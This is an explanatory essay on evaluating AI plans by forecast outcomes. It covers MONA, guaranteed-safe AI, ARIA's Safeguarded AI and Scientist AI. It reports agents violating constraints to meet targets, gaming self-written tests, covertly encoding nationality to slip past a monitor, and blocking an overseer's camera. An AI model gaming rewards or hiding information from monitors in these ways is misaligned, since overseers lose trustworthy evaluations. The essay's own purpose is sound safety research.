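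AI agents sometimes break rules to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents 40 scenarios in which they might violate an ethical, legal or safety constraint to meet a performance target. When later asked to assess their own runs, the models often rated their conduct as unethical. A judge who saw the agents' actions would therefore probably have caught many violations in runs that looked successful from the target figure alone.

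Rewarding results doesn't always lead to cheating. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had language models run companies in a simulated coffee market to maximise net income. No agent traded with or messaged its rival roaster. The agents had no target to reach and faced no threat of replacement, and the researchers note that pressure to meet targets is a common cause of accounting fraud in real firms.

### Putting the means into the outcome

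Moral philosophers have a standard reply to this objection, called consequentializing. Consequentialism usually holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics answer that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it has the best results. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method for answering such criticism, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant according to a theory and build them into the consequences. If promises matter, a broken promise counts as a bad part of the outcome. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory.

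The recipe needs a broad idea of an outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, philosophers now commonly include everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, and so the act itself. For the pipeline, this means that the predictor should forecast a history h, made up of actions and the situations they lead to, instead of a final state:

outcome score of p = E[ J(render(h)) ], with h = (action 1, situation 1, action 2, situation 2, ...)

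If the judge takes 30 points off for the lie about insurance, the dishonest plan scores 50 and the honest one still scores 80. The method also handles uncertainty, so a plan under which officials have a 0.4 chance of telling the lie scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory in this way so that he can apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain.

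### Where the reply runs out

Counting lies as bad features of the future isn't the same as following the ordinary rule against lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, but a future with one broken promise seems better than a future with two. Similarly, suppose one lie by the town would prevent two by property developers. A judge who deducts 30 points for each lie takes 30 off the future in which the town lies and 60 off the one in which it doesn't, so the judge will approve the town's lie.

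Consequentialists usually answer that outcomes can rank differently for different people. On this view, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the future in which he keeps them. Brown objects that no single ranking of outcomes would then work for everybody. This objection matters less for a pipeline that always scores plans for the same town, because the judge can deduct more for the town's own lies than for other people's. But many people think it can be wrong to tell one lie to avoid telling several later, and a judge that deducted a fixed amount for each of the town's lies would favor telling the one lie.

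Brown describes two other kinds of theory that no single ranking of outcomes can reproduce. Some theories contain absolute prohibitions, so a person whose every option violates somebody's rights can't avoid acting wrongly. A ranking always puts at least one option at the top. Other theories accept anything close enough to the best. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. An option worth 80 is then wrong beside options worth 100 and 120, but right beside options worth 100 and 60. The option worth 100 is right in both cases, so a ranking would have to put the option worth 80 below it in the first case and level with it in the second.

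A designer can avoid both problems by changing how the pipeline uses the scores. A veto can reject every plan, and a rule can accept any plan that scores at least 80% as high as the best one. Brown's proof concerns theories that always choose the highest-ranked outcome, and a pipeline doesn't have to do that.

The most important objection for the pipeline concerns whether acts are wrong because of their outcomes. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. Some consequentialists reply that the wrongness comes from our reasons for preferring one outcome to another. On either view, a judge who deducts 30 points for a lie has to recognise it as a lie and decide how much it matters, which is a judgment about the plan. The judge still has to do this when reading about the lie in a forecast, but relies on the forecaster's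 description of it instead of the planner's.

### Somebody has to narrate the plan

The forecast now has to describe what people did, and someone has to choose the wording. "Officials informed residents about their insurance" and "officials frightened residents with a false claim about insurance" can describe the same visit. Words for actions, such as "persuade" and "pressure", often imply a judgment of the action.

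The predictor may also lack relevant information. A structured plan might contain only the step "notify the 400 households", but whether the plan involves a lie depends on what the notice says. The wording of the notice is part of the action, unlike the proposer's claim that residents will be delighted with their new homes. A designer can therefore show the judge every letter and script the plan would use, and still withhold the proposer's case for the plan. The judge then loses less, though a letter written to persuade residents may persuade the judge too.

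The proposer's intentions are harder to recover from a forecast, which contains the notice and its effects but not the reasons for writing it. If the notice is wrong about insurance, it may be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the proposer believed. The proposer's reasons might appear in the proposal text, or in the reasoning an AI writes before it settles on a plan, if that reasoning is honest.

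### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Another approach is to judge the plan without using its outcomes. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), describes training an AI on an overseer's approval of each step to address reward hacking, where an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Reward hacking that takes several steps is particularly hard to detect, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

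The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the sum of all later rewards. MONA trains it to increase only

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but it relies on the overseer's foresight and gains nothing from a step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

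Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The test-writing step had a separate reward for validity and correctness, but not for thoroughness. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.90 and trivial ones 0.88, and the code then passes half of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so trivial tests score higher (0.88 + 1.00 = 1.88) than thorough ones (0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40). MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward, so thorough tests score higher (0.90 against 0.88).

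The real results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, the rewarded decision always matched nationality, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted that decision only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to covertly signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and called for "careful consideration" of an English teacher's identical finances.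 Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but didn't affect the MONA agent's.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model's earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

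The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original study's published data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and an ideal overseer, it blocked the camera in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

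### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also came close to testing the pipeline in a version of the loan task that replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's reward depended on how good that decision was. Although the agent was still trained one step at a time, it learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which led the fixed model to use nationality in its decision.

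The forecast in this experiment correctly predicted the decision the fixed model would make, and the scoring rule counted that decision as correct. But the decision relied on information the agent was supposed to remove, which the score didn't cover. A scoring rule that treated the use of nationality as part of the outcome would have fixed this, but only if somebody had noticed the hidden signal.

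A better predictor could have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who uses a prediction market to set approval. Traders might notice the hidden signal, predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good. Farquhar and colleagues also order ways to construct approval by safety. They consider it among the safest for the overseer to predict how he or she would finish the task. At the unsafe end, the overseer observes real results, which recreates ordinary training. Letting the AI finish the task in a simulator is near that end, though it removes any incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

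### The overseer needs foresight too

An overseer who approves a step such as "survey the riverside soil" has to predict that the step will help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it. Using MONA means giving up good strategies that people can't understand along with the bad ones, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

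Judging plans by their predicted consequences can still work when the predictions are imperfect. In Camera Dropbox, adding random errors to the overseer's approval meant the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well, which made camera-blocking more likely. But even with large errors, it was possible to find a number of steps that gave good performance without blocking.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best of these, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent was trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most results came from a single run. Heath points out that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

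MONA also doesn't solve the problem that led designers to withhold the proposal text. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by making a human rater think the step will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action first may make this easier. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA to be used with other methods that catch misleading single steps. Hindsight simulation is one candidate because it targets this behavior, but they expect its reliance on outcomes to encourage cheating over several steps.

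### Text, outcomes or both

A designer can show the judge the proposal text, the forecast outcomes, or both, with a separate score for each. The table compares the faults the judge can catch in each case.

| Fault or omission | Text only | Outcomes only | Both, scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer exaggerates the benefits | Only if the judge sees through it | Yes, if the predictor isn't misled | Yes, if the predictor isn't misled |
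| The plan involves a lie or a threat | Yes, if the text admits it | Only if the forecast narrates it | If either one includes it |
| The proposer gives a warning that the predictor missed | Yes | No | Yes |
| The plan fakes a good result | Only if the text describes the trick | Not if the forecast shows only appearances | Only if one of them reveals the trick |

Having both scores helps only if the designer combines them sensibly. In the original flood example, the levee had a text score of 65 and an outcome score of 64, while relocation had 85 and 56. Averaging gives the levee 64.5 and relocation 70.5, so relocation wins again because of its persuasive description. Taking the lower of each plan's two scores prevents a persuasive description from raising a plan above its outcome score, and the levee wins, 64 to 56.

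If training uses the lower score, a proposer that admits a risk may lower its text score and lose, so it would learn to leave out warnings, which are among the main reasons to read the text. A designer could avoid this by keeping the text score out of the proposer's reward and using it only to prompt investigation. For example, relocation's two scores differ by 29 points and the levee's by one, which is a good reason to ask what is missing from the relocation text. The judge should also rate the forecast before reading the text, or a different judge should rate it, so that the description doesn't influence the outcome score.

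None of the available experiments trained the same proposer under all three arrangements, so each covers only part of this comparison. The shopping study supports adding outcomes to the text. Gu and colleagues' results support rating forecasts over rating proposed actions, though nobody had trained their web agent to get high ratings from the judge. The loan experiment is a warning against training on simulated outcomes.

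The most important distinction is probably between using outcome scores to choose a plan and using them to train the AI that proposes plans. A town choosing between two finished plans can rank them by outcome score, read the letters officials would send, and reject any plan that depends on a lie. If the town also trains the proposer on those scores, the proposer has an incentive to find lies that neither the forecast nor the letters reveal.

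## How do guaranteed-safe AI designs use the same separation?

Guaranteed-safe AI designs also separate predicting a plan's effects from deciding whether those effects are acceptable. They replace the judge with a mathematical rule, and the score with a proof that the plan follows the rule or a limit on the chance that it doesn't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone can't justify great confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may never find the situation in which it goes wrong. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

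### A model, a specification and a verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or a single plan it has produced, against the specification and returns a guarantee with a number attached. In symbols, with π for the rule by which the AI picks its actions, m for the world model and ψ for the specification:

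m(state, action) = a set of probability distributions over what happens next

ψ(π, m) = a number between 0 and 1

V(π, m) = the verifier's range or estimate for that number

The number might be the probability that nothing unacceptable happens. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls within permitted limits.

The model returns a set of probability distributions instead of a single one so that it can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know the odds of a flood but not whether one will come, which is ordinary (Bayesian) uncertainty. They may also not know the odds, which is Knightian uncertainty. If they know only that the yearly chance of a flood is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the model keeps the whole range instead of settling on 1%.

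Dalrymple and colleagues add two requirements. The specification should express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of those effects. Current language models would fall far short of the requirement for the world model, since they passed only about 5% of the tests in which an action changed something its description didn't mention.

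The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
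| 3 | Causal models that human experts fully audit | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
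| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a formula for how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The pipeline of predictor and judge ranks near the bottom of all three scales. A language model that forecasts outcomes is a level 1 world model. A human judge is a level 1 specification, and a language model that applies written criteria is level 2. An outcome score comes with no guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could follow.

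One system can mix levels. A designer might model a sensor very rigorously and the people near it much more loosely.

### The flood plans again

Suppose the river town's specification has a single clause, which says that over the next ten years the chance of water entering an occupied house must be at most 0.10. The proposer submits the levee, and the engineers put the yearly chance of overtopping between 0.5% and 1.5%. The verifier has to allow for the worst value in that range:

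upper limit = 1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 ≈ 0.14

The levee fails the check. It would have passed with a single best estimate of 1% a year, which gives 0.096. The proposer then submits a higher levee with a range of 0.2% to 0.8% a year, which passes with an upper limit of about 0.08.

Whether relocation succeeds depends on what the residents do. In the pipeline, a persuasive proposer could win by raising the predicted chance of a good resettlement. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, so they suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists what each person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then checks the specification against every possibility on the list.

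The town's model therefore lets every household leave or stay. Some may stay on streets that flood every few years, so the relocation plan fails. It fails even if it describes the residents as eager to leave, because it has to be safe if they aren't. The proposer could repair the plan by paying for a low flood bank around the old streets, which would make it safe however many people moved.

With this protection, the verifier may reject a plan that would very probably have gone well, and if the model allows too many possibilities, no plan will pass. A plan that passes isn't necessarily a good one, because a safety specification only rules out unacceptable effects. The town would still need some way to choose between two acceptable plans, perhaps by having a judge rate forecasts.

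### What changes without a judge

A formula gives the same verdict however the proposer describes the plan, so framing has no effect at that step. It can also express rules that a ranking of outcomes can't, such as a flat ban on any plan in which officials send residents a notice that is false in the model. People outside the project can also read the specification and challenge it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which became possible because each side could check the other without trusting it.

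The specification should also be something a plan can satisfy completely, so that going further earns no reward. A proposer always gains from an extra point on the outcome score, but under the town's clause it gains nothing by cutting the risk from 0.08 to 0.07, or by finding an error in the model that makes the risk look like 0.07.

A proposer can still benefit from an error that makes a failing plan pass. Suppose one plan in ten passes because it is safe, and one in a thousand passes only because the model is wrong. About 1% of the plans that pass will then be faulty. If the specification is so strict that only one plan in 10,000 passes because it is safe, and the model makes errors at the same rate, about 91% of the plans that pass will be faulty. A stricter specification therefore needs a more accurate model to keep the share of faulty plans low.

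The specification can also refer only to things the model represents. If the town's model contains water levels, addresses and money, no clause can mention whether residents still trust the council. A learned model may not even have a variable for a simple fact like "the diamond is in the vault". At level 4, designers get around this by training a neural network to recognise a concept such as harm. This brings back something like a judge. A thorough search may then find states of the world that the network misclassifies, a risk that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

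They also sketch a formal definition of harm, in which framing can still enter through the choice of default even though there is no judge. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a household's life is worth 0.5 after relocation and would be worth 0.7 behind a levee. If the default is the household's life today, at 0.6, relocation harms it. If the default is a future of repeated floods, at 0.4, it doesn't. In the pipeline, whoever describes a forecast can choose a new default for each plan, while in a guaranteed-safe design somebody chooses one default in public and it applies to every plan.

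The guarantee itself is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan with a proof covering n steps meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With a 1% chance of error each year, the chance of no error is 0.90 over ten years and 0.61 over fifty. To limit the damage, the designers want a monitor that watches for observations inconsistent with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system. They also suggest authorising an AI for short periods and checking it again before each renewal. Both measures suit an AI that operates floodgates better than a one-time decision to move a neighbourhood.

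### Can anyone model a whole town?

The most common doubt about this approach is that the world is too complicated to model. Weather is chaotic, societies are even harder to predict, and a model that predicted people accurately might have to be as intelligent as they are. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but still valid. They also argue that any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a model only makes those assumptions explicit.

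Their boldest reply is that the scenarios that worry people most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do this, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but the AI's own model may be a mass of numbers that verifiers can't use and experts can't audit. An AI might also do great harm with a poor model, by trying things and adjusting.

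Critics also question whether a model can cover only the variables that matter for safety. In the town, whether anybody drowns depends on who is at home, whether they hear the alarm, whether the road is open, and whether a new council has cut the budget for the pumps. That budget may depend on an election, which depends on jobs, so predicting whether anybody drowns could be as hard as predicting everything.

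The model doesn't have to predict these things if it can allow for all of them. It can include the case where the council cuts the budget to nothing, and a plan passes only if the houses stay dry even then. This works only when a plan can be made safe in the worst case, as the higher levee can. A system that gives medical advice can't rule out a patient who takes ten times the dose, so no advice will pass unless the designers limit what the model assumes patients might do, and setting those limits requires predicting how people behave.

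The paper's examples cover this whole range. For translating a program from one language to another, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. For a medical adviser, it is a model of the human body and its surroundings, and for a system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, it is a model of the climate under different interventions. The translation task looks like difficult but ordinary engineering, whereas nobody has a model of the human body that could support a proof.

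### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple had already applied these ideas to advanced AI as a whole in the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal from late 2022. It shares its name with the researcher Eric Drexler's model, in which separate systems specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. In Dalrymple's version, people and AI systems build a formal model of the parts of the world that matter most for safety, and the parties concerned negotiate the requirements. An AI then looks for a plan inside the model. People carry out the plan only if it passes verification, and they keep watching for signs that the model is wrong. The proposal depends on a large bet that a list of requirements short enough for people to understand would rule out the worst catastrophes, so that nobody has to write down everything people value.

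The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a £59 million programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. According to its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA looked for uses in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

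In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

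ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only if dangerous systems have to pass through it. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out the new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, giving a similar political reason. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the new thesis focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

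ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million in current funding for three to six teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams will use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that they will work in eight-week sprints while a separate team attacks what they build. The programme ends in late 2027.

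ARIA gives speed and politics as its reasons, not the difficulty of modelling society, but that difficulty is smallest for software. The approach also has its best results in software. In an earlier American military research programme, components with formal proofs, including a small operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. These proofs covered the behaviour of software, not the effects of a plan on a town.

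The tools are more general than this first use. ARIA still wants a common language for world models, specifications and proofs that could handle power grids, supply chains and epidemics. It also funds work on how people with different interests could agree on a specification. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people still have to trust the specification and its assumptions, and Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting these right for a real system remains hard.

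### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also worked on the 2024 paper, is trying to build a predictor that could handle open-ended questions like those about the relocation plan. His non-profit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe its central part as a system that has no goals of its own and estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of evidence.

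Today's language models learn by imitating text, so they may also pick up the motives of the people who wrote it. Training on human approval then rewards answers for their effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid both problems. In their design, a separate process rewrites the data before training so that facts and claims look different. A measurement stays a fact, but the sentence "the residents want to move" in a planner's report becomes "the planner wrote that the residents want to move". The predictor then has to explain why the planner wrote it, and one possible explanation is that it is true.

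This suggests that the pipeline's predictor could treat claims in a proposal as things the proposer said, and estimate separately whether they are true. But the researchers haven't shown that this would work against a proposer trying to mislead the predictor, and they leave hostile queries for future work.

Ordinary code around the predictor, the scaffold, turns its estimates into decisions. When an agent proposes an action, the scaffold asks how likely a specified harm is if the action goes ahead and how likely it is if the system holds back. In simplified form, it blocks the action if

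log-odds of harm if it acts − log-odds of harm if it holds back > α

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose an action raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%. The difference is about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 1 lets it through. If the chance of harm is 50% with the action and 48% without it, the difference is only 0.08 and either threshold lets the action through, because holding back would be almost as dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside account of the design, gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch and has to pass such a check first.

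### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the town publishes the predictor's estimate of the chance that relocation will succeed. If it publishes 0.6, enough families trust the scheme to make the real chance 0.6. If it publishes 0, everyone stays because nobody wants to be the only family on the hill, and the real chance is 0. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, meaning that each is accurate because the town published it.

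Now suppose the developers train the predictor on the accuracy of its published forecasts, using the squared gap between forecast and result. When a forecast p matches the real chance, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the forecast of 0.6 and zero for the forecast of 0. Training will favour the forecast of 0, which ruins the scheme, because a certain failure is easier to predict than a likely success. This happens even though the training rewards only accuracy and doesn't penalise relocation itself.

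The predictor therefore has to be indifferent to which outcome occurs, even when one of them would make it look better. Bengio and colleagues use the term "consequence invariance" for the training rule meant to ensure this. Developers train the predictor on a fixed data set, and they may not use anything that happens after a forecast is released to reward the current predictor or to choose between versions of it. Later events can enter a larger data set for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations. The rule is restrictive because human forecasters improve by seeing how their published forecasts turned out, and a developer would naturally want to keep the version with the best record.

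Indifference doesn't determine which number to publish, so the scaffold asks the predictor counterfactual questions. It can ask what would happen if the town published nothing, which has a single answer but describes a town that never hears the forecast. It can also ask what would happen if the town published a particular number, such as 0, 0.6 or 0.9. The predictor treats that number as set from outside, not as evidence of its own estimate, which removes the circularity and gives each question one answer.

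The answers may show that any of several forecasts would come true, as they do here. Choosing between them means choosing the town's future, which is a question of value, not prediction. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, under written criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that having several consistent forecasts is then a problem for the scaffold, not the predictor. If no forecast would come true, because people would react against any number they saw, the scaffold picks one that comes as close as possible to being true.

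### How much the argument for Scientist AI covers

The main safety result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their distance from the ideal one, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one distance, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

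They argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would need many false reassurances that fit together, and such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident. They expect C to be modest because a training process that ignores consequences does not select for it.

The pattern may not be rare, because a single flaw in what a predictor learned could make it miss 100 separate warnings at once, and such a flaw may not be rare. If the predictor instead missed each warning independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance of missing all 100 would be 1 in 10^100. Bengio and colleagues answer that even a predictor with such a flaw would have to maintain a consistent set of errors about safety. The theorem assumes that training doesn't strongly favour such predictors, and they argue for this but don't prove it.

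The argument also leaves out several risks to the river town. It addresses hidden goals but not honest mistakes. If the data include nothing about the village downstream, an honest predictor will give a low probability of harm there, and the scaffold won't block the levee. The argument doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or larger agents that developers build on top of one.

The design also doesn't fully solve the SmartVault problem, in which a predictor represents facts that it doesn't report. The predictor must state its reasoning as sentences and give each one a probability, which should bring out whatever it can put into words, but it may still hold beliefs that it can't express. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie, and he considers this enough for safety.

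So far the case for Scientist AI is theoretical. LawZero describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The nearest evidence is the tests of ordinary language models as safety checks, which had mixed results. Those models had none of the special training that Bengio proposes, so the results don't show how well his predictors would do.

Critics also worry about timing. Leading AI systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match, so a careful predictor may arrive after the systems it was supposed to guard against. The project's chances improved in September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from the Canadian and German governments, some of it for computing power. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other companies' models, so it wouldn't have to replace them. But a guardrail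 still has to predict what a more capable agent's plan would do, and if it can't, the safe response is to block the plan. Dalrymple shares the worry about timing. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he thinks a complete guarantee of reliability may not come soon enough, and that the most realistic option is to control and limit the damage.
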